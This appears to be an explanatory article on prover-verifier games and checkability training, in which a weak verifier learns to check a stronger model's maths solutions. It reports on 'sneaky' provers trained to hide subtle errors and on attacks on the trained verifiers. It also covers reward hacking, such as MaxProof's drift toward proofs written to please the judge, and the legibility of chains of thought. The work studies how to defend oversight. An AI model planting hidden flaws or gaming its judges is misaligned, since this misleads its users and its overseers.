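Nobody specified that the messages should contain coordinates, but the verifier could use the messages only to move its windows, so there was little else for them to convey. Anil and colleagues imposed this restriction partly so that people could see where the verifier was looking. They report that training also succeeded when the verifier could rotate, stretch and rescale its view.

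The protocol that emerged resembles the one with divisors. If the image contains a blue plus, the prover sends its location, one of the windows moves so that the plus appears in its usual place, and the verifier accepts. If the plus is red, the prover sends the location of the patch that looks most like a blue plus, and the verifier looks there and rejects.

Here the verifier receives a location in both cases, and the cases differ in what the image shows at that location. This is good evidence that the verifier checks the prover's claim instead of relying on a clue in the message that gives away the answer. The attacks also support this. Further training of the prover never fooled the verifier, to the precision of the reported figures, while optimised messages fooled it on about 1 percent of the images without a blue plus.

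The cooperatively trained verifier again accepted every false claim. The paper doesn't describe the code this verifier learned, but it could be simple. For example, the prover could point to any mostly blue patch for "yes" and beyond the edge of the image for "no". An attacker could then get a "yes" on many images with a red plus by pointing to a mostly blue patch elsewhere in the image.

Training was more delicate in this task. The researchers first trained the prover to classify the images itself until it was about 80 percent accurate, and found that training it to convergence at this stage made the final result worse. In the game, each player initially received one update per step. Whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75 percent for twenty consecutive steps, the researchers gave the prover more updates per step, up to fifteen. This brought the game closer to one in which the verifier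 commits first, by the argument that the slower side is in effect the leader.

Even so, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The reported figures come from the best of four runs, at the point where the frozen verifier was most accurate against optimised messages. Because the same attack was used to select the verifier and to test it, 0.99 is a best case. A verifier from an arbitrary point in training could be easier to fool. The result against further training of the prover looks more reliable, because the verifier had reached a perfect score on that test well before the selected point.

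### What the attacks could have missed

Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier might accept false proofs that are hard to find. Both of their attacks follow gradients, making small changes in whichever direction raises the score for "yes". In FindThePlus, an attack that takes only improving steps could stop too early, because moving the window from one near-miss to a better one may require passing over parts of the image that look worse.

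Research on image classifiers suggests that a stronger prover might fool the trained verifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences against manipulated images and found that seven relied on making gradients uninformative. These seven appeared to defeat attacks that followed gradients, but the researchers got around them with other techniques.

Sampling is another limit. If an attack fails on all of 1,000 randomly chosen no-cases, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. That figure also assumes that the attack finds every false proof in those cases.

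The success rate of attacks can also be low even when the prover signals the category through its choice of what to show, rather than by showing evidence for it. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a set of fourteen images. Category A has six images with one fish each and one image with six fruits. Category B has six images with one fruit each and one image with six fish. Each fish and fruit appears in both categories, so seeing a particular fish doesn't reveal the category. Yet a verifier that takes any fish as proof of A and any fruit as proof of B will be right on twelve of the fourteen images, and an opponent can exploit the rule only on the other two. Larger sets of the same kind could make these exceptions rarer still, which would weaken the pressure on the verifier to abandon its rule.

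The choice of tasks also made success easier. Both tasks have a perfect checking rule that a person could state in one sentence. Wäldchen and colleagues note that many classification problems have no perfect rule if the size of the evidence is limited. Anil and colleagues also knew the right protocol, so they could recognise it when they inspected the verifier's windows. They left problems with no known protocol for future work, where they would have had to rely much more on the attacks.

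The comparison with cooperative training tests only the effect of giving the prover a reason to mislead. It doesn't show whether the game works better than other ways of making a verifier robust, such as training it on a fixed collection of false proofs.

These experiments date from 2021 and were small even then. The erasure-channel networks were trained on a laptop, and FindThePlus needed only one graphics processor. Three years later, Hammond and Adam-Day called the work an important first step, but limited to small models and problems. By then, Kirchner and colleagues had run the same kind of test on language models by training new provers to attack the verifier from each round of their game.

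## How is the game trained with language models?

In the 2021 experiments, the prover sent a short code and always argued for "yes". Language models can write a full argument in ordinary words, and most questions people ask them have many possible answers. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the game to such models, using grade-school maths problems. Their prover reads a problem and writes a worked solution that ends in a number. Their verifier, a much smaller model, reads the problem and the solution and gives the solution a *convincingness* score, which should be higher if the final answer is right.

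In one of the problems, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The question is how old the father is, and the answer is 45. The verifier only has to score a solution ending in 45 above one ending in 36, and doesn't have to work out the father's age itself.

The team calls its method *checkability training*. It runs in rounds, and each round trains the verifier first and the prover second.

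### How a round works

The problems, all with known answers, come from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems, and from another 100,000 that ChatGPT generated. The researchers split the problems at random into two halves and trained the prover on one half and the verifier on the other, so the verifier can't score the prover's solutions by remembering the answers from its own training.

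Both models belong to the GPT-4 family and had light training on mathematical writing beforehand. They differ in *pretraining compute*, the amount of computation used in a model's initial training on large quantities of text. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), puts the difference at about a factor of a thousand.

In the yes-or-no game, the prover became the verifier's opponent whenever the correct answer was "no". A maths problem always has a right answer to argue for, so the researchers had to instruct the prover to act as an opponent. A single model plays two roles, each half the time. As the *helpful prover*, it must explain every step and then give its answer. As the *sneaky prover*, it gets the same instructions plus a paragraph telling it to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point the flaw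 out. The stated purpose is to make a study aid.

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. If V is the verifier's score, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(V(right solution) − V(wrong solution)) + a small penalty on the squares of the scores

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the right solution scores 1 and the wrong one −1, the first term is 0.13. With the scores swapped, it is 2.13. Only the difference matters to this term, so the verifier could add 100 to both scores at no cost, and the penalty is there to keep scores near zero. Because both solutions answer the same problem, the verifier gains nothing by scoring every solution to an easy problem highly.

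In round 0 there are no sneaky solutions yet, so the verifier trains on solutions from the initial prover, which makes ordinary mistakes. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds replace some of the initial prover's solutions. Each earlier round contributes an equal number, half of them right and half wrong, and the total number of solutions per problem stays the same.

The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning. The prover writes a batch of solutions to a problem in either its helpful or its sneaky role. Each solution receives a reward, and training makes solutions with higher rewards more likely. A small penalty limits how far the prover drifts from its initial behaviour. In the main runs, the round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high on average as the helpful prover's right ones.

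For the next round, both models go back to their initial weights, and only the verifier's training data change. A later verifier gets no more training than an earlier one, so if it is harder to fool, that must be because of the examples it was trained on. OpenAI explains that a trick that worked in one round appears among the wrong solutions in the next verifier's data, and the prover then has to find another.

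This arrangement approximates a game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first, because the prover has thousands of training steps to adapt to a frozen verifier. The match is imperfect because each verifier is trained only on replies the prover wrote for earlier verifiers.

### What counts as a correct solution

A computer program marks a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one, without checking the steps. A solution to the problem about Shawna's father could state that 3 + 3 = 9 and still count as correct if it ended with 45.

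One sample solution in the paper calculates the total weight of five animals and their container. In the problem, a pink frog weighs the same as a green toad. The solution mistakenly describes the frog as a green toad, but its total of 260 pounds is right, so the program would count the solution as correct.

The verifier learns to predict whether the answer is right, so even a perfectly sound verifier would not guarantee that the reasoning is correct. This probably matters little for short arithmetic problems, since a wrong step usually spoils the result. It would matter more for multiple-choice questions, where a guess is often right, and for long proofs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) criticises earlier methods of training verifiers for assuming that a correct final answer implies correct steps. Training also requires a known answer to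 every problem, which limits where the game can be used.

### Rewarding the prover

The reward that worked best combines the verifier's score with the correctness of the answer. Kirchner and colleagues call it *signed relative convincingness*. For each batch of solutions to one problem, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score.
2. If the result is zero or less, the reward is −1, whether the answer is right or wrong.
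3. If the result is above zero and the answer suits the role (right for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one), the reward is the centred score.
4. If the result is above zero and the answer doesn't suit the role, the reward is minus the centred score.

For example, the verifier might score four solutions 2, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.5. The second and fourth solutions have wrong answers.

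| Verifier's score | Final answer | Centred score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Right | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the wrong solution with a score of 1 earns more than the right solution with a score of 0. The researchers put convincingness ahead of correctness because training went better that way. A prover in either role first has to write a solution that the verifier rates as more convincing than the prover's other attempts, and the correctness of the answer affects the reward only if the solution passes that test.

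The team also tried two simpler rewards. Under *correctness-gated convincingness*, a solution receives the verifier's score if its answer fits the prover's role, and otherwise receives −2, which is lower than almost every score the verifier gives. The other reward is the verifier's score alone, with no roles.

| Verifier's score | Final answer | Correctness first, helpful | Correctness first, sneaky | Convincingness alone |
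|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | Wrong | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Right | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that the game has the right equilibria if the prover's reward meets two conditions. Let v be the verifier's score, here between 0 and 1, and let q be 1 if the answer suits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. The conditions on the reward r(v, q) are:

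- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂, so an answer that suits the role always earns more than one that doesn't;
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among answers that suit the role, the more convincing solution earns more.

The verifier's loss can be any function that is zero only when right solutions score 1 and wrong ones score 0. Each prover role supplies half of the solutions the verifier judges. By the theorem, a verifier and a helpful prover form part of a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when they are complete and sound. They are complete if the helpful prover answers every problem correctly and always gets a score of 1, and sound if every wrong solution any prover could write gets a score of 0.

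An equilibrium must be sound because, as in the yes-or-no game, the sneaky prover would exploit any wrong solution that scored above 0. It must also be complete. If the helpful prover answered some problem wrongly, it would gain by switching to a right answer, by the first condition. If its answer were right but scored below 1, the verifier's loss would be above zero, and a verifier that moves first could reduce it.

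The theorem assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models can produce different text for the same problem and can follow only some of those rules. Like the theorem for yes-or-no problems, this one needs a verifier that can reach zero loss, which a small model may be unable to do. The theorem supports the choice of rewards, but it doesn't show that a weak verifier can learn to check a strong prover.

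In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee object that the definition of completeness requires the prover to be right about everything. They argue that a model can realistically get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs of the rest. Under the definition, a prover that missed one problem in a thousand would fail even if anyone could check its other 999 solutions.

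Of the three rewards, only the one that puts correctness first meets both conditions, as long as its penalty is lower than any score. The reward based only on convincingness fails the first condition because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. The signed reward also fails it whenever a mildly convincing wrong answer earns more than an unconvincing right one, although this reward produced the best training.

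### Wrong solutions become harder to sell

In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Within each round, the verifier gave steadily higher scores to solutions from both the helpful and the sneaky prover. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose but dipped near the end of each round, possibly because it shares its weights with the sneaky prover. The sneaky prover eventually learned to write wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's right ones.

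This took longer in later rounds. Since the prover starts each round from the same weights, the delay suggests that the verifier had improved.

The flaws also changed. One solution from late in round 0 is for a problem about a student who spends three hours on three exams. It adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. A solution from late in round 3 works out how two flatmates should split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, when a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. It divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow correctly from that number, so a reader who didn't check the division would find nothing wrong. The solution rounds up to four gallons and gets a total of $200, or $100 each, when the right answer is three gallons and $75 each.

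The researchers measured this change by having GPT-4 judge small portions of sneaky solutions separately. Over the rounds, the portions became more valid on average, but the worst portion of each solution remained very poor. The flaws had become confined to less of each solution, but GPT-4 could still find them.

### Attacking the trained verifiers

The delay in later rounds is weak evidence by itself, because the sneaky prover shares its weights with a helpful one, which could also slow it down. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers only to be sneaky, against frozen verifiers from five rounds. They ran three attacks, one with each of the rewards above.

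The two attacks with a sneaky role succeeded if at least 95 percent of the attacker's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's right ones. The attack that trained only for a higher convincingness score succeeded if the attacker's accuracy fell below 20 percent.

Attacks generally took more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three attacks for 8,000 training steps from round 1 onward. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to the attacks that used the signed reward or convincingness alone until round 4.

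A separate test used solutions from the helpful prover. The researchers took equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to a problem and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was right. A verifier that scored at random would pick a right solution half the time. The team drew up to 2,560 solutions per problem, and larger samples are more likely to include a rare wrong solution that looks convincing. Verifiers from later rounds picked right solutions more often, so they had improved at catching the helpful prover's unintended errors as well as deliberate ones.

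These attacks measure how much training an attacker needs, which is useful if the threat is someone with a limited budget. They don't measure the share of wrong solutions that a verifier accepts. Because the researchers' criterion uses averages, an attack could fail by it and still produce some wrong solutions with very high scores. An attacker that was convincing enough to meet the criterion but wrong only 70 percent of the time would also count as a failure.

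The attackers were also limited in kind, since they all started from a model similar to the helpful prover and learned from the verifier's scores through reinforcement learning. None of them optimised each message directly using the verifier's gradients, as the 2021 test did. That is harder with text because words are discrete, but other researchers have done it to attack language models, and Kirchner and colleagues say that a fuller evaluation would include such methods. Their practical definition of soundness covers only provers from the same model family as the helpful one.

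An attacker that only follows instructions is easier to resist than a trained one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it for up to twelve rounds. Neither model had special training for the task. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, or 6.1 percent. When the researchers also told Sonnet that its judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1 percent. Sonnet could not learn between attempts what persuaded Haiku, so by Kirchner and colleagues' measure it had zero training steps as an attacker.

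### Verifiers that are too small or too large

Training dynamics were similar when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. The researchers report two failures outside this range.

| Verifier's pretraining compute relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read |
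| 1/1,000 | Attacks took longer in later rounds, but two of the three still succeeded until round 4 |
| 1/100 | All three attacks failed after round 0 |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust; provers were accurate but hard to read |

Training with the smallest verifier made the prover write nonsense. One of the prover's solutions to the problem about Shawna's father begins with a long series of promises to introduce "useful notations" and "useful concepts". It then gives 3 × 5 as 190, switches to dollars, and ends with the answer that somebody paid $385.

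Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such a small model can't check the solutions. If the verifier can't follow the arithmetic, the prover gains more from wording that happens to raise the score than from clear reasoning. For the equal-sized verifier, they suggest that two very similar models share blind spots, so the sneaky prover can predict which errors the verifier will miss and keep fooling it.

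Poor settings may have caused both failures. The researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, then used the same mixture for the other sizes, and they say they can't rule out this explanation. The results support giving the prover between about sixty and a thousand times the verifier's compute in this experiment, but they don't establish that an equal-sized verifier must fail.

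### Learning who wrote the solution

After round 0, a verifier can do well in training without checking any arithmetic, because most of the right solutions in its data come from the helpful prover and most of the wrong ones from the sneaky prover. If the two write differently, for instance because one always begins with "First", the verifier can learn to identify which prover wrote a solution instead of looking for errors. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions doesn't solve this, because the verifier can still use the prover's identity to predict whether a solution is right.

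The researchers measured this by training a very small classifier to tell which role had written a solution. They repeated the test every 400 steps and reported the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one. A value of 1 means the classifier always separates the two, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The value was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last round.

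The change probably happens because style works like the tells in the yes-or-no game. Once the verifier gives higher scores to solutions in the helpful prover's style, the sneaky prover gets more reward by copying that style, and the next verifier has to tell right solutions from wrong ones some other way.

This did not happen with the reward that puts correctness first. The two roles remained easy to separate in every round, and the number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

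The four solutions in the earlier tables suggest why the rewards differ. Under the correctness-first reward, the sneaky prover gets −1 for the least convincing wrong solution and −2 for any right one, so it can improve its reward immediately by giving wrong answers of any quality. Under the signed reward, the same poor solution earns −1, no more than an unconvincing right one, so the prover has a stronger incentive to become convincing before it becomes wrong. In the experiments with the correctness-first reward, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly while its convincingness rose more slowly. Kirchner and colleagues think that the two roles soon developed distinct styles, and that the verifier then learned little about errors from their solutions.

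They present this as a hypothesis. The small classifier shows that a shortcut was available but doesn't establish that the verifier took it. The reward may also have needed better settings or more rounds. Still, the comparison is a reason for caution about relying on the theorem, because the reward that met its conditions gave the verifier an easy way to avoid learning the task.

### Training for convincingness alone

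When the prover has no assigned roles, it writes both the right and the wrong solutions, so the verifier can't tell them apart by who wrote them. Kirchner and colleagues call this version *iterative goodharting*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They trained the prover to raise its score until its accuracy fell below 20 percent, then gave the next verifier a balanced sample of right and wrong solutions from throughout that training.

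Maximising an imperfect score eventually led this prover to give mostly wrong answers, even though no one had told it to deceive. This collapse generally took longer to happen in later rounds, so the verifiers did become more robust. Verifiers with between 0.3% and 1% of the prover's compute improved the most. But against attackers trained with the other two rewards, the verifiers improved only in some cases, and the team found no clear benefit for human readers. Giving a prover a sneaky role seems to lead to a kind of error that this training doesn't always produce.

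The same drift occurs in larger systems. *MaxProof*, a paper from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, describes training models to write proofs for olympiad-style maths problems, with a language model as the judge. In an early attempt, training scores rose, but the share of false positives also grew, from 2.9 to 8.0 percent. A false positive was a proof that scored at least 0.7 in training but at most 0.3 with an independent judge.

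Meanwhile, the proofs had grown from 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and 70 to 80 percent of them now used templates such as numbered step headings and a section called "Verification". The share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10 to 90 percent. At difficult points, the model wrote phrases such as "it can be shown" instead of a derivation. MiniMax concluded that the model had learned to write what the judge scored highly rather than getting better at maths.

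For its next model, M3, MiniMax made the judging stricter. Another model first rewrites each proof in a standard format, so that presentation affects the score less. Three differently configured judges then score the proof, and the lowest score becomes the reward. A trick therefore has to work on all three judges to score well. The stricter judging rejects more good proofs and slows training, but MiniMax accepted that to reduce false positives. The finished model, which also searches among many candidate proofs and repairs them, passed the human gold-medal threshold on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

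MiniMax relies on its design to protect the judge, rather than retraining the judge on successful attacks as the prover-verifier game does. MiniMax also used some of the strongest models available as judges, so its results don't show that a weaker model could check the proofs.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) also trains a proof writer on a verifier's scores without a sneaky role. When the writer had to produce and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier found faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore had the verifier score the self-assessment too, so that the writer got a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it. The game of Kirchner and colleagues instead rewards the sneaky prover for hiding flaws, which are useful only because the verifier trains on them.

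### A replication and two successors

Kim and Lee repeated checkability training in 2026 with models that anyone can download. Their prover was Llama-2-7b-chat, and their verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters. They used 16,000 grade-school problems, split evenly between the prover and the verifier.

They found training too slow at first and made two changes to speed it up. They gave the sneaky prover the right answer, so that it no longer had to work out the answer in order to avoid giving it, and they rescaled the scores so that every batch had the same spread. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and a different loss for the verifier.

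The main patterns matched those in the original. The helpful prover's accuracy again began to fall partway through a round. By round 4, the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores even after eight passes through the data, and Kim and Lee stopped there. The final accuracy was low, which raises the question of how much accuracy is lost by training for checkability. The replication is useful because OpenAI did not release its models or their exact sizes. It supports the account of how training unfolds, but they used the game as a baseline for their own method and did not repeat the separate attacks on the verifier.

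*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to single steps instead of whole solutions, which addresses the problem of right answers with faulty reasoning. A "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step from a solution to include an error, and a critic has to find the error. Both start as copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The winner of each contest gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1.

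To check whether an altered step is really wrong without asking a person, the method has another model complete the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error if the model reaches the right answer at least 75 percent of the time from the original and never from the altered version. This lets the method use known final answers to label individual steps. The test also discourages the generator from presenting harmless changes as errors. When the researchers removed the reward for causing real failures, only 12.1 percent of its altered steps caused them.

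After one round of training, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 76.8 percent on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the errors. By then, the opposing generator fooled it only 13.2 percent of the time, and training on more contests between the two lowered the critic's accuracy to 72.0 percent. Chen and colleagues then matched the new generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5 percent of the time. Training on those contests instead raised accuracy to 77.7 percent. They suggest that the critic learns little from a one-sided game and may overfit. When a sneaky prover stops succeeding, it may therefore be a sign to stop training as well as a sign that the verifier is robust.

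Juneja and colleagues use a similar game, in which both players start from Llama-3.1-8B. They train the verifier on equal parts correct steps from reference solutions and altered steps from generators. They include steps from past as well as current generators so that the verifier can still detect earlier kinds of alteration, much as Kirchner and colleagues kept solutions from earlier rounds. When other models used this verifier to choose their steps on maths benchmarks, their accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best competing verifier.

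Both of these games succeeded with players of equal size, the setting in which checkability training had failed. But they were designed only to produce a better error detector, and did not train a helpful prover to write checkable solutions. Their sneaky players could also change only one step at a time. The critic in *SPC* also writes out an analysis before it decides, while the verifier of Kirchner and colleagues gives only a score.

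In both, the model that judges the steps could still learn to go by who wrote a step rather than whether it is correct, since the correct steps in training come from one source and the faulty steps from another. The ProcessBench result is some evidence that the critic in *SPC* learned more than this, because its opponent wrote none of the steps in that benchmark.

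## Do solutions that a small model can check become easier for people to check?

The small verifier in checkability training stands in for a person. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem applies only to that verifier, and text that a model can easily score could still be hard for a person to follow.

The researchers trained the prover on judgements from models rather than people because developers already rely on models to judge other models' output, and because human feedback may run short as systems become more advanced. Using models also let them vary the gap in ability between prover and judge. Experiments on people are needed to test whether this training also makes solutions easier for people to check.

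### Seventy-five contractors, 45 seconds each

Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge solutions to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K test set. Contractors had 45 seconds to mark each solution true or false, without a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. The researchers told them to be lenient about language, to judge the whole solution and not only its final answer, and to guess if they ran out of time.

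The researchers took solutions from the starting model, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from a prover rewarded only for correct answers, after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. For each problem, they used at most one right and one wrong solution from each model. They dropped about a third of the problems in each round because those problems yielded only right or only wrong solutions. Each contractor judged equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model, so guessing would have given 50 percent accuracy.

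No contractor worked for more than four hours, which limited the effects of practice and tiredness, or learned whether their judgements were right. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person.

Contractors could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were right. They were noticeably slower and less accurate when checking solutions from the prover trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The correctness-only prover began solving each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Late in training, its writing was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

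Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately from round to round and needed less time to reach a correct judgement. By the end, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and contractors judged the two models' solutions about equally well. Checkability training therefore kept solutions legible but didn't make them easier to judge than they had been at the start. The starting model had learned from derivations written by people, so its style may have been hard to improve on.

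The dropped problems complicate the comparison between models. A very accurate model gets many problems right every time, so the problems on which it gives both right and wrong answers are probably harder than average. If the researchers dropped problems separately for each model, this could explain part of the trouble contractors had judging the correctness-only prover's solutions. It can't explain why contractors got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. That prover also became more accurate over the rounds, so the problems left for it should have been harder and its solutions more difficult to judge.

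The average also combines how often contractors accepted correct solutions with how often they rejected wrong ones. The second rate matters more for protecting people from wrong answers.

### What rests on the pilot

All the wrong solutions in the main study were unintended mistakes. The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions comes from an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

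| | Main study | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 75, of whom four were excluded | 10 |
| Time limit | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Order | Solutions assigned at random | Earlier rounds first, over about a month |
| Solutions judged | Starting model, correctness-only prover, helpful prover | Sneaky prover, prover trained for convincingness alone, helpful prover trained with an equal-sized verifier |
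| Main result | Helpful solutions became easier to judge over the rounds | Sneaky solutions became harder to judge; training for convincingness alone made no significant difference |

Contractors in the pilot judged the rounds in order, so any change in the contractors themselves would look like an effect of training. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions was fairly high at first and then fell. The flaws may have become subtler, as GPT-4's ratings of the same kind of solution suggest, but the contractors could also have become less accurate because they grew tired of the task over the month. Practice would have raised their accuracy and hidden part of any decline caused by subtler flaws.

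The lack of improvement from training for convincingness alone is similarly uncertain. A small improvement might not show up in a sample of ten people, and tiredness could have cancelled it out. The human data for the equal-sized verifier have the same weakness.

The paper's abstract nonetheless presents both the decline on sneaky solutions and the improvement on helpful ones as evidence that legibility to small models transfers to people. If the decline is real, it is also a warning that a sneaky prover from a late round could be better at fooling people than one from an early round, because people, unlike the verifier, get no training on sneaky solutions between rounds. The main study gives good evidence that people can judge an honest prover's work, but there is little evidence that they can avoid being fooled by a dishonest one.

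### Judging, following and understanding

Researchers use "legibility" for several different things. Kirchner and colleagues contrast it with *explainability*, which means giving an account of how a model reasoned, whether or not the reasoning was right. A legible solution lets the reader decide whether it is correct, however the model arrived at it. If a prover gives 89 as a factor of 8,633, its answer is legible because anyone can do the division, but it doesn't explain how the prover found the factor. Conversely, a faithful account of a model's internal calculations could be too complicated for anyone to check.

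People can judge a solution correctly without understanding all of it. A contractor, for example, can reject one after spotting a single bad multiplication. But a student who wants to learn the method, or a programmer who has to modify the code later, also needs to understand how the solution works. Kirchner and colleagues note that research on code has measured legibility by whether people can trace what a program does, find its bugs or summarise its purpose, and they describe their own measure as one of many.

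The study also tested only fast reading. A solution that takes two minutes to read will do badly under a 45-second limit even if it is clear, so some of the damage from correctness-only training could be due to length. A time limit is still reasonable if people will have to review large amounts of AI output quickly. But the study doesn't test whether a careful reader would eventually find the error, which is what matters for a decision that justifies a week of checking.

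People can misjudge solutions even with unlimited time. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave undergraduates ten solutions to GSM8K problems with no time limit. One solution was correct and the other nine each contained a planted error. When the solutions were shown as ordinary text, students spent about 65 seconds on each, classified 73.5 percent correctly and found the exact faulty step 66.1 percent of the time.

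Other students saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram, with quantities as nodes and calculations as links. They classified 85.6 percent of the solutions correctly and located 85.2 percent of the errors, in slightly less time. The study used data from 125 students across four formats. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent on classification, so these scores mainly measure how often students caught errors and are a poor measure of how often they rejected good solutions. Still, the layout made a large difference even with the same reasoning, so training the prover is only one way to make solutions easier to check.

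### Do small models judge as people do?

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models judge a language model's answers to 40 competition maths problems. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a placement test each judged eight answers without the model's reasoning and eight with it. Three inexpensive models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged all 40 answers both with and without the reasoning.

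| | Answer alone | Answer with reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Students' accuracy | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Models' accuracy, answering at once | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models' accuracy, thinking first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The reasoning helped models that had to answer immediately, but it didn't help the students. The students' accuracy fell by only four judgements out of 152, which is too few to show that reasoning harms people. They could probably solve the problems themselves and so learned little from someone else's solution. The same may be true of adults judging grade-school maths, so both studies are a weak guide to problems that the reader couldn't solve.

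When both saw the reasoning, models that answered immediately agreed moderately with the students. Their *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement, was 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means the two always agree. This gives some support to using a model as a stand-in for a person, but the two would still disagree in many cases.

Presentation may be one reason model judges and people disagree. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite solutions in numbered steps, in a more formal style or in simpler language, without changing the answer. On GSM8K, all three styles made model judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, regardless of which of three models had written the solutions. But the students in Zhou and colleagues' study benefited when the same reasoning appeared in a clearer format. The comparison is loose, because an interactive diagram changes more than a rewrite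 does, but it suggests that a prover trained against a small model might miss improvements that would help people.

Model judges did benefit from new information. In one method, a model compared a solution with other attempts at the same problem, then rewrote the solution to point out where the others disagreed with it. This improved the judges' judgements on both maths datasets tested. For example, a reader who learns that two of five attempts got a different total knows where to look for a mistake.

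### Does training for correct answers still make reasoning hard to read?

Later evidence mostly concerns the other half of the 2024 result, that rewarding a model only for correct answers makes its solutions less legible. Developers have since trained many *reasoning models* largely in this way. These models write out their working in a long *chain of thought* before giving a separate final answer. In the 2024 experiment the working and the solution were the same text, whereas a reasoning model with a messy chain of thought may still give the user a clear answer.

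*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and two other models often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their working, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models were more legible. OpenAI's o3 model wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its working. One participant in a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* attributed this to drift, because nothing in o3's training had rewarded it for writing like a person. That explanation would also fit the prover trained only for correctness.

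Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) found much higher legibility in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the working of five models on difficult tasks, and average legibility ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2 percent, even though Jose had found its working often illegible. This may be partly because Emmons and colleagues rated only working that led to a correct answer, to exclude cases where the model was simply confused.

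Their result is compatible with the 2024 one because they measured whether a person can follow the text, and their scale gives full marks even if the text is long, wanders or contains mistakes. Such text could still be too hard for a contractor to check in 45 seconds. But their scores suggest that training for correct answers doesn't have to produce the gibberish that Kirchner and colleagues saw.

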